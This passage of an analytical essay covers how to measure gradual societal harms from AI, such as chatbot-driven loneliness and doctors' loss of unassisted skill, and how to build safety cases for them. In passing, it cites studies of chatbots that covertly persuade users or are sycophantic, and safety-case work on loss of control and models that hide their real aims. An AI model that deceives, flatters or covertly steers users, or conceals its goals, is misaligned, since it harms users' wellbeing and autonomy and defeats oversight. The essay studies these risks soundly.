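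This comparison works only until July, when the second pair gets the tool, so it can reveal at most six months of gradual loss. It also needs more patients, because those at the same clinic tend to have similar results. Statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ measures how similar their results are. With 200 patients per clinic and an assumed ρ of 0.01, the required sample rises from 820 patients to about 2,450, or 12 to 13 clinics, on each side.

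When a company releases a product to everyone at once, researchers often have only records of what people did. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) uses social media posts over time to estimate the long-term effects of companion chatbots, partly because people remember their past states poorly. Conversation logs can also cover long periods of ordinary use, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) cautions that they were not designed to establish causes.

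In a cohort study, researchers follow the same people for months or years without deciding who uses the system. They can see which change came first, but people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who don't. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a cohort in which lonely people turned to chatbots more, and those who did became lonelier over time. When the researchers used a broader measure of social connection, they found only the first link. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. That estimate comes from the 439 users who answered the follow-up survey, and users who had interacted more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued. Any cohort can lose the people the product helped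 or harmed most.

Of these designs, only a population survey can show how common a loss is across a whole country, including among people who never use the system. It needs a random sample and, to show a decline, must be repeated with the same questions. Even then, it cannot separate the system's effect from everything else that changed in those years. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a single survey in Guangzhou, found less loneliness among those who used AI for company, but more among users who depended on it emotionally. Because the survey was not repeated, it cannot show whether lonely people became dependent or dependence made people lonely.

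### Trials of chatbots, loneliness and dependence

Most randomised trials of chatbots and loneliness have lasted between two and four weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation, and measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and compulsive use. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up worse on all four measures, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonelier people may have talked more. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month. No group went without a chatbot, so these changes could have been due to the season.

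Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a model's internal activity to create five versions that were more or less eager to form a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging (out of 100) than the colder ones, but the gap fell to four points by the twentieth session. Sadness at parting from the chatbot grew faster among people with the relationship-seeking versions. The versions had no discernible effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health.

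Attachment was strongest at a moderate dose and weaker at the highest one, which complicates the comparison with noise. A limit on how friendly a chatbot may be would therefore need to rule out a middle range. Kirk and colleagues also estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person comes to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Stakeholders would need to decide whether that pattern is a loss if the person's health is unchanged.

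Three other experiments compared people who used a chatbot with people who didn't. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people chatted with the companion Replika or played word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among that study's 183 participants. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week study of 296 new university students. Texting another student reduced their loneliness, but a supportive chatbot reduced it no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell slightly faster over a semester among students with a well-being app than among those without it.

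Other results are mixed. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which suggests that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that after three weeks with a chatbot that readily agreed with them, people were less satisfied with their real social interactions. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on the longest intervention, in which severely lonely Chinese students who used Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months.

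In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, whose members also met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely. Some said they had asked friends or relatives for help that they would normally have sought from AI. The effect was larger among people who had held their accounts for longer, as one would expect if the effect of using AI accumulates, but long-standing users may differ in other ways. The result is also fragile because 86% of the 14-day group but only 74% of the one-day group completed the intervention's last survey. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this difference and got similar estimates.

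Several of these trials were too small to rule out a modest harm. For scores on a scale, detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups requires about 15.7/d² participants in each. The table uses this formula to estimate the smallest difference each trial could detect, assuming equal groups where the exact sizes are unknown.

| Trial | Length | Groups compared | Smallest difference it could reliably detect |
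|---|---|---|---|
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 3 weeks | Replika and word games | 0.41 |
| UBC Psychology | 2 weeks | Chatbot and journal | 0.40 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | 14 days and one day without AI | 0.25 |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Text and one of the voices | 0.22 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking and colder versions | 0.14 |

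These figures assume a simple comparison of final scores. Researchers can improve on them by adjusting for each person's starting score or by surveying people repeatedly. Kirk and colleagues' confidence interval implies that their study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.07. The word-game study found no effect, but this is much weaker evidence because the study would probably have missed a harm several times that size.

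### Evidence against accumulation

The best direct test of a slow influence concerns political opinions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a test on 3,160 people in three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (about one percentage point), compared with 0.36 (21 points) for the single open conversation.

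The result differs from what an analyst would expect if many small pushes added up to a large one. The experiment is better evidence that the covert effect is small than of its exact size, because with groups of about 1,050 people it could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.12 standard deviations without adjustment. The topic also came up only naturally, so the test was realistic but didn't show what a chatbot could do by raising the topic every day.

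Whether the effect would keep growing after eight weeks depends on how quickly each push fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of one persuasive conversation remained a month later. Suppose covert persuasion continues at a constant rate and each push fades steadily, to about 40% after a month and 16% after two. The shift in opinion would then level off at about 1.2 points, with about four-fifths of it occurring in the first eight weeks. If instead the 40% that remains after a month never fades, the shift would reach about five points after a year. A trial with a second follow-up several months later could distinguish these cases.

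A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, cite research in which social media use was associated with better mood in some adolescents, worse mood in others and little change in the rest. Suppose a chatbot makes one user in ten lonelier by 0.3 standard deviations and has no effect on the others. The average effect is 0.03, and researchers would need about 17,400 people in each group to detect it. If they could recruit only vulnerable users, they would need about 175 in each group. But they would have to identify those users before the trial, because a search through many subgroups afterwards will usually turn up a difference by chance. Li and colleagues argue that safety assessments neglect gradual harms, but they also warn against treating repeated use as harmful in itself.

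### Indicators with a trigger and an action

A clinic cannot run a new trial every month, so it needs measurements it can take during ordinary work. A leading indicator is a measurement that warns of rising risk before the loss occurs. Leveson proposes deriving such indicators from the assumptions behind a design, because most accidents follow a change that makes one of those assumptions false. The analyst lists the assumptions during the hazard analysis, and someone later checks whether they still hold. At Moerdijk, one assumption was that the catalyst would not react with the chemical used to warm it up. Chemical plants commonly track leaks, but Leveson argues that tracking them would not have revealed the growing risk before the industry's major accidents of recent decades.

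UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, uses safety performance indicators in a similar way. Each indicator ties a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt. Analysts can use Leveson's approach to help choose what to measure, and the UL 4600 approach to see which part of the argument has to change when the result is bad.

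Both approaches can apply to an unintended side effect because neither requires a component to fail. The table gives two indicators for the colonoscopy tool, using the rates assumed in the skill equation.

| | Exposure | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumption** | Each doctor gets enough unassisted practice | Doctors still find adenomas in about 28% of patients without the tool |
| **Measurement** | The share of a doctor's examinations in the past four weeks with the tool on, at all hospitals, updated weekly | The unassisted detection rate across the service each quarter, adjusted for patients' age and sex |
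| **Trigger** | More than 25% | Less than 26% |
| **Action** | The hospital schedules that doctor for unassisted sessions until the share is back to 25% | Managers check workload and withdrawal times within two weeks; if these do not explain the fall, they halve the use of the tool and test each doctor |

The exposure indicator gives the earlier warning. A doctor who used the tool for every examination would lose about 8% of unassisted skill in four weeks, so the hospital would have time to act before the loss reached 10%. But the trigger will be wrong if the assumed rates are wrong.

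The performance indicator doesn't depend on those rates, but it is noisy. With 648 unassisted examinations a quarter, a rate that stayed at 28% would measure below 26% in about one quarter in eight, giving a 42% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the true rate had fallen to 25%, the indicator would detect the fall in about seven quarters out of ten. Lowering the trigger to 25% would reduce false alarms to about one quarter in 22, but the indicator would then miss half of such falls. It is better to keep the higher trigger and make the first response easy, so managers begin by checking records. By the time this indicator triggers, some patients have already gone home with a missed adenoma, so it is a leading indicator only for the larger loss in L-1.

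Measurement can also cause some of the loss in L-2. Suppose a clinic would otherwise use the tool for every patient, and the tool raises detection by eight percentage points, as in the pooled trials. Performing 648 examinations without it to measure the doctors' skill would leave about 52 more patients with an undetected adenoma. The clinic could instead test doctors on recorded examinations, which are safer and give every doctor the same cases, but don't test how well a doctor moves the camera.

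### When the loss appears too late

An indicator is useful only if the clinic can respond before the loss becomes too large. Suppose doctors use the tool for every examination, the clinic tests their skill every 13 weeks, and managers take another four weeks to change the schedule. At the assumed forgetting rate of 2% a week, doctors who started just after a test would lose 29% of their skill before the schedule changed. They would then need to work without the tool at all for about 18 weeks to get back within the 10% limit. Lowering the trigger would not help, because the loss passes 10% in just over five weeks, before the first test. The clinic has to test more often, decide faster or slow the decline by using the tool less.

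Testing can't catch some losses in time, however often it is done. A missed adenoma may take years to become a cancer, and some hearing loss is permanent. In such cases, a clinic or an AI company can limit exposure, as the noise rule does, if it has some idea of how exposure leads to harm. If it doesn't, it can limit how fast exposure grows, for example by waiting for results from the first group of users before adding the next. The wait has to be at least as long as the loss takes to appear. If a harm takes 18 months to appear, a company that checks for complaints each month before doubling its users will learn almost nothing about that harm from the checks.

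The chance to measure the loss can also disappear. Zhao and colleagues point out that as fewer people remain who don't use AI, it becomes harder to study the effects of starting to use it. They recommend experiments that take AI away from existing users. Such an experiment detects only what recovers while the AI is gone, so the more irreversible the loss, the closer the measured effect would be to zero. If years of use had permanently reduced people's ability to make friends, two weeks without AI would not restore it, and those people would look the same as the ones who kept using AI. Researchers should therefore record a baseline before release and, where possible, keep a comparison group that gets the system much later.

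If the system works, the comparison group misses its benefits. If the detection tool really adds eight points, withholding it from one clinic in ten would mean about eight more missed adenomas for every 1,000 examinations across the service. For a drug or a medical device, many people would accept withholding the benefit for a year to learn about a lasting harm. For a loss that spreads between people, such as a decline in checking, the comparison group would have to be a whole region or profession, and its members might start using the system anyway.

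Before release, the people who set the trigger should also agree on what to do when it is reached. Once a hospital has booked more patients because the tool saves time, or trained new doctors only with the tool on, switching it off will be much harder than in the first month. The hospital can keep that option open by retaining staff who can teach unassisted examination and by rehearsing a week without the tool. Park and colleagues' model, in which people need existing skill to relearn, implies that these steps matter most before the decline is large enough for most studies to detect.

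## Writing a safety case for gradual societal effects

A developer that has chosen a limit, a measurement and a response still has to persuade other people that these choices are good enough. Companies in several dangerous industries do this with a safety case. AI developers have begun to write safety cases too, mostly about catastrophes.

### What a safety case contains

The table shows the parts of a safety case, using the Polish clinics and the rates assumed earlier.

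| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what is true of the system | The service keeps each doctor's loss of unassisted skill at or below 10% |
| Context | Says where and when the claim applies | Four clinics, one version of the tool, use in at most a quarter of examinations |
| Evidence | Supplies data or results | Each doctor's log of assisted examinations, and the unassisted detection rate |
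| Argument | Explains why the evidence supports the claim | At this level of use, practice makes up for forgetting, and audits would reveal a decline |
| Known doubts | Lists what could make the claim wrong | The forgetting rate is a guess |

The argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim, is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found an AI safety case template that attached evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence was enough. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, add a separate argument wherever a reader might have doubts, for example about whether the analysts found every hazardous scenario.

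Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha explosion, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people. Chronic losses produce no such disaster, so regulators may never feel the same pressure to demand safety cases for them. A safety case can still cover a chronic loss, because its claims can be about a rate instead of an event.

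Leveson and others have also criticised safety cases. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence they work, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible. A review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. That danger is probably greater for slow losses, because no accident will expose a bad argument.

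### What AI developers' cases have covered

Much of the later work on safety cases for AI builds on *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues. It describes four kinds of argument: that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. It rates 16 examples for practicality, strength and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none gets the top rating on all three. According to Feakins and colleagues, Clymer's group defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) focused its own work on safety cases on loss of control and autonomy.

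These arguments fit gradual effects poorly. A developer cannot argue that a chat assistant is unable to make people lonelier, because the ability that might do so is conversation, the product's purpose. Controls that block dangerous replies do not help if no single reply is dangerous. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also describes claims that hold only under stated constraints. These fit better, because a developer could claim that an assistant is safe as long as certain monitoring continues.

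Feakins and colleagues criticise developers' safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and update it until the system is retired. Continued updating matters especially for a slow loss, because most of the evidence appears after release.

They also ask who decides which hazards count, and whether a model that pursues a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it causes billions of dollars of damage. But their own worked example covers two catastrophic hazards: a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that hides its real aims.

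To reduce the weapons risk, a developer might train the model on human ratings of its answers, but this can make the model more sycophantic, meaning that it agrees too readily with users. Feakins and colleagues say the person responsible for the risk may then choose to accept the extra sycophancy. In the three-week trial described earlier, people who used a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social interactions. A developer could therefore control a catastrophic risk by accepting a gradual one, which the safety case would record only as a side effect.

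### Why acceptable replies are not enough

Li and colleagues describe a related mistake, "trajectory neglect", in which assessors concentrate on catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents and so underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. Assessors should not conclude that a system is safe for sustained use just because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable.

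Their example is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may keep endorsing the same interpretation and learn which explanations the user accepts, until the user finds it hard to consider others. A reviewer who read only one reply would find nothing to object to. Reading longer samples does not solve this if the reviewer still grades only the final answer.

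If a developer checks 10,000 randomly chosen replies and finds none unacceptable, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of replies are unacceptable. A user who gets 20 replies a day for two years receives 14,600, so even this result is consistent with about four unacceptable replies per user. More importantly, the check does not measure the combined effect of the other 14,596.

Li and colleagues do not treat repeated use as harmful in itself, because repetition can help people learn, and good advice often changes what people believe or do. They cite a study in which people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion. An assessor who suspects harm must therefore name the adverse outcome and test whether using the system causes it. Li and colleagues present their own example as a possible mechanism and do not claim that assistants generally behave this way.

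They also accept that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products, so they want the evidence required to depend on the product's role. A tool for one isolated task would need less than a personal adviser that people consult every day. This seems reasonable, although developers often market the same assistant for both uses.

### A worked case for a chat assistant

Suppose 3 million of a hypothetical country's 50 million adults use a chat assistant every day, and its developer wants to argue that the assistant does not make too many of them lonely. The safety case's top claim should include the same details as loss L-1.

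> C-1: At the end of any two years of daily use, the share of the assistant's adult users who are often lonely is at most five percentage points above the share expected if they had used no chat assistant.

The bearers are the daily users, the quantity is the share who are often lonely, the baseline is life without any chat assistant, and the period is two years. The context should specify the survey question that defines "often lonely", whether the assistant remembers earlier conversations, and which updates the claim covers. It should also exclude children from the claim, since they would need their own case.

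At the limit, 150,000 extra people would be lonely, and the developer has to explain why anyone should accept this. A limit by itself would also allow the full five-point rise even if a cheap change could prevent it. British safety regulation has a principle that the organisation responsible for a risk must reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A developer that followed this principle would have to make the cheap change even if the measured rise was only two points.

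Four sub-claims support C-1.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: the developer knows the main ways daily use could make people lonelier, and the design limits each | A hazard analysis, tests over long conversation histories, and interviews with long-term users | A plausible route that the analysis omitted, or a test in which the assistant grows steadily surer that a user's friends are at fault |
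| Measured effect: the rise is below five points | A randomised trial whose whole confidence interval is below five points | An interval that reaches five points, uneven drop-out, or an effect that is still growing when the trial ends |
| Monitoring: the developer would detect a larger rise before it reached five points | Repeated surveys of users and a comparison group, with a trigger set in advance | A comparison group that has started using assistants, or a major update between surveys |
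| Power to reverse: the developer can bring the rise down within six months | A trial in which users recover after the developer removes a feature, and a named manager with authority to remove it | Users who stay lonely, or who move to a rival product with the same effect |

To test the mechanism, Li and colleagues suggest checking whether an assistant that infers a user's weakness in one conversation reuses it in an unrelated one. Developers can run such tests with simulated users, but simulated distress is not evidence about real people. Developers could therefore use these tests to show that the assistant behaves well over a long history, but not that its users are less lonely as a result.

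To support C-1, the developer has to rule out a rise of five percentage points in the share of people who are lonely, which is a stricter test than most trials apply. A trial with 100 people in each group, a fifth of them lonely at the start, could find no difference and still be consistent with a rise of 11 points.

If the assistant has no effect, a trial with about 1,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of showing that any rise is within the limit. If the assistant causes a rise of four points, which is still within the limit, the trial would need about 27,000 people in each group to have the same chance. A safer product therefore needs a smaller trial, which gives the developer an incentive to make the product safer.

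A trial is also likely to be shorter than two years. Suppose a six-month trial with 2,000 people in each group finds a rise of one point, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 3.5. The result is within the limit at six months, but if the effect grew at a steady rate, it would reach four points after two years, and the upper end of the interval would reach 14.

The developer can address this gap by giving the safety case an expiry date. If the true effect were at the upper end of the interval and grew steadily, it would pass five points after about eight and a half months, so the case should expire by then unless new results extend it. This gives reviewers a fixed date to ask for results, which they would otherwise lack because the loss is slow. If the effect accelerated, that date would be too late, so the developer should also measure the effect before then. The remaining two sub-claims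 matter most after the trial, when the developer has to detect a growing effect and reverse it.

Li and colleagues warn that detecting a harmful pattern can require sensitive records of people's conversations, and that safety should not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. The developer could estimate C-1 by surveying volunteers instead of building a psychological profile of every user, although the people most attached to the assistant might decline to take part.

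C-1 is also about an average, which could hide a large effect on a few isolated people, so the developer should add a second claim for people who were already lonely when they started.

### When every provider passes and the total does not

A rise of five points among 3 million users adds 0.3 percentage points to the share of the whole country's adults who are often lonely. Suppose stakeholders have agreed that AI assistants together should add no more than two points, or a million people. If ten providers of the same size each reach their own limit, the total is:

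10 × 0.3 = 3 percentage points, or 1.5 million people

Each of the ten providers' safety cases passes, but the country is half a million people over the limit. This can happen even if all the evidence is accurate, because none of the cases includes a claim about the national total.

A badly chosen baseline would make this worse. Suppose one provider withdrew its assistant and all its users moved to a rival with the same effect. The number of lonely people would not change, so the provider could truthfully say that its product adds no loneliness compared with a world without it. All ten providers could say the same, and their contributions would appear to add up to zero even though the country was three points worse off. C-1 avoids this by comparing users with people who use no chat assistant.

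There are at least three ways to deal with the shared limit.

| Remedy | What each provider claims | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared budget | Its assistant adds no more than its share, such as 0.2 points | Someone to divide the limit and enforce the shares | Small shares are hard to verify, and effects may not add up neatly |
| A regulator's case for the sector | Its data and controls are accurate | A public body that can measure the total and act on all ten products | The body may lack a baseline, and somebody else must review its case |
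| A claim limited to one's own contribution | Its assistant adds no more than 0.3 points, and it makes no claim about the total | Only the provider's own evidence | Nobody shows that the total is acceptable |

With a shared budget, each of the ten providers would have to cut its contribution by a third. An eleventh provider would reduce everyone's share again, unless newcomers had to buy part of an existing share. Established companies might welcome that rule because it would keep out competitors. Verification would also require large trials. A national share of 0.2 points allows a rise of about 3.3 points among one provider's users. If the true rise were three points, a trial would need roughly 240,000 people in each group to show that the provider was within its share.

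A budget also assumes that the total harm is the sum of the contributions. This may be false, because some people use several assistants and because loneliness may spread, for example if users see less of friends who don't use an assistant. If those friends were in a trial's comparison group, the trial would underestimate the harm. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treats collective harms that exceed the sum of individual ones as a mark of systemic risk.

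A regulator could avoid this problem by surveying the whole population, including the friends. It could also order changes to all ten products at once, so users could not avoid them by switching. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes a similar approach to risks that accumulate, in which a network of bodies each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators track risks to the banking system. But in a normal safety case regime, the operator writes the case and the regulator judges it. A regulator that wrote its own case would need an independent reviewer, and might be reluctant to conclude that its own supervision had failed.

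A claim about its own contribution is the only remedy a developer can adopt alone, and it is honest if it is clearly worded. However, it does not establish that the product is acceptably safe, because that also depends on how many other such products are on sale. If each provider contributes 0.3 points, six providers add 1.8 points, which is within the national limit, but seven add 2.1, which exceeds it.

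The most practical approach is probably to start with these limited claims and require every provider to use the same survey question, baseline and period. Anyone could then add up the results, at least roughly. Each case should also list "the total from all providers is below two points" as an assumption and name the organisation that checks it. If no organisation does, the assumption is unsupported, and the developer should not call the product acceptably safe on this point.

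### Applying the form to larger scenarios

Loneliness is a relatively easy case because researchers can measure it and compare users with non-users in a trial. Some accounts of gradual risk, however, concern entire economies and political systems.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes each risk as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is AI displacing human labour, and the consequence is humans losing autonomy. The displacement could take decades, so it is hardly an event. For environmental harm from data centres, the paper lists growing use of carbon-intensive energy as the event, but acknowledges that no single event triggers the harm. An analyst can therefore enter a trend as the event, but the model has no field for how fast the trend is moving or how much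 harm has already occurred.

A more serious difficulty is that STPA defines a hazard as a state to be prevented, but the hazard here is AI with general capabilities, which most people want. Under the pathway model, too, managers can do little upstream and must act mainly on how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. A developer trying to write a safety case for this scenario could describe the mechanism and perhaps monitor employment, but it could not run a trial in which half of an economy had no AI, or reverse the displacement by changing one product.

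Kasirzadeh proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In her scenario, set in 2040, AI has been used for years to manipulate and monitor people, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. A cyberattack on power grids on three continents then leads to economic crashes, unrest and war.

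Most of this scenario is a slow cause of a sudden loss, like the corroded tank. A safety case that addressed only the collapse would treat the lost jobs and privacy as warning signs, although they are themselves chronic losses. The risk of collapse also can't be calculated the way the shared limit was, because Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds for later work. The disruptions also differ in kind and amplify one another, so 0.3 of manipulation can't be added to 0.3 of unemployment.

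She considers the objection that such effects are too complex to track, and replies that their complexity is a reason to build better monitoring and simulations. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't help someone who has to sign a safety case now, because they need evidence that the simulation is right.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a scenario that needs no triggering event. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, buy things, pay taxes and cooperate. In the United States, for example, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI takes over most work, companies and governments will have less need to keep people satisfied. People could lose influence even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked, and they might keep getting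 richer for a while as it happened.

Gradual societal effects are the clearest example of a chronic and distributed loss among these scenarios, since everyone bears the loss, and nearly every part of the worked case fails for them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several quantities to track, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. But they acknowledge that many of the societal systems involved have no external reference point for measuring how well they serve people. An analyst could record a fall in workers' share of income and still not know how much influence people had lost.

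The scenario is also an argument against writing a separate safety case for each loss. If governments taxed AI profits and gave the money to people who had lost their jobs, incomes would recover, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer relied on their taxes. The policy that allowed a safety case about income to pass would make the political loss worse. Analysts would need to check each remedy against the other losses, as the clinic does when it checks a limit on the detection tool against L-2.

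*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises the scenarios of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. In a safety case, that assumption would belong in the context, where a reviewer could challenge it. The criticism does not weaken the worked case for loneliness, because that case concerns a product that millions of people already use.

### Whose job it is

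If a developer's safety case cannot cover these larger effects, they must be addressed another way. Habli and colleagues propose a wider safety case, in which arguments about the AI model and the surrounding system support an ethical argument at the top. The ethical argument covers benefits, harms, people's autonomy, and whether the system distributes all three fairly. It claims, among other things, that no group bears risk without any benefit and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities.

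To make the ethical argument for the chat assistant, the developer would have to consider whether the 150,000 extra lonely people are the same people who benefit from it. C-1 does not require this. The scheme also allows several systems to support one ethical argument, so a single claim about the total could in principle cover all ten providers. But Habli and colleagues do not say who would own such an argument, and they concede that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements. Their examples include a robot that helps people dress, a satellite that detects wildfires, and software that recommends drug doses for sepsis. Each is a particular system with identifiable operators, so the examples do not show that the scheme works for a whole society.

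European Union law offers a different route, through the idea of systemic risk. The term has several meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for risks that arise from widespread deployment, as distinct from misuse and malfunctions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes systemic risks as ones that do not require any single AI system to behave badly and for which responsibility is spread across many actors. Either description would cover the loneliness example.

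The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through products built on the model. Hacker and colleagues conclude that a risk probably qualifies only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. The Act may therefore exclude loneliness caused by chatbots if old ones make people just as lonely as new ones, however many people are affected. A model could even lose its systemic-risk classification when a better one appeared, even if its users were just as lonely as before.

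The code of practice that accompanies the Act specifies four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It also tells developers to look for other risks, including risks to public health and to society as a whole, so a developer could include loneliness. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this indirect route will lead companies to consider harms outside the four.

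They think an older EU law, the Digital Services Act, identifies systemic risk better. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not their technology is advanced, and it explicitly covers serious mental harm and behavioural addiction. This is much closer to C-1, but a stand-alone assistant may not count as a platform or search engine. Both laws also make each company responsible for assessing risk. Because nobody has set a limit for the total, ten companies could all comply and together still create too much risk.

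A third view is that such effects are a matter for public policy. Most of the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose are policies, such as taxes on AI revenue, legal requirements for human oversight, and faster and more representative democratic processes. The arguments for this view are strong. A company has no authority to decide how much unemployment or loneliness a country should accept, and it has a financial interest in the answer. It also cannot reverse effects that its competitors help to cause. A developer's safety case that claimed to cover the future of democracy would probably produce paperwork without reducing the risk.

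But public policy depends on information that only developers have, such as how people use each assistant and what changed in an update. Developers can also act faster than legislators, at least on their own products. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and they give a reason not to rely on governments alone. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI will have the money and the motive to influence policy, so governments may become less able to prevent the loss as it grows.

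The sub-claims in the worked case suggest how to divide the work between developers and public bodies. A developer should have to make the safety argument for any effect that it could measure among its own users and reverse by changing its own product, which includes most of C-1. A public body should set the shared limit, maintain the national baseline and have the power to change every product at once. Governments would be mostly responsible for effects on employment or political influence, but developers should still report their own contribution to these effects in a common unit. In most countries, no public body yet has these duties for loneliness, and a developer's safety case should list this gap among its known doubts.
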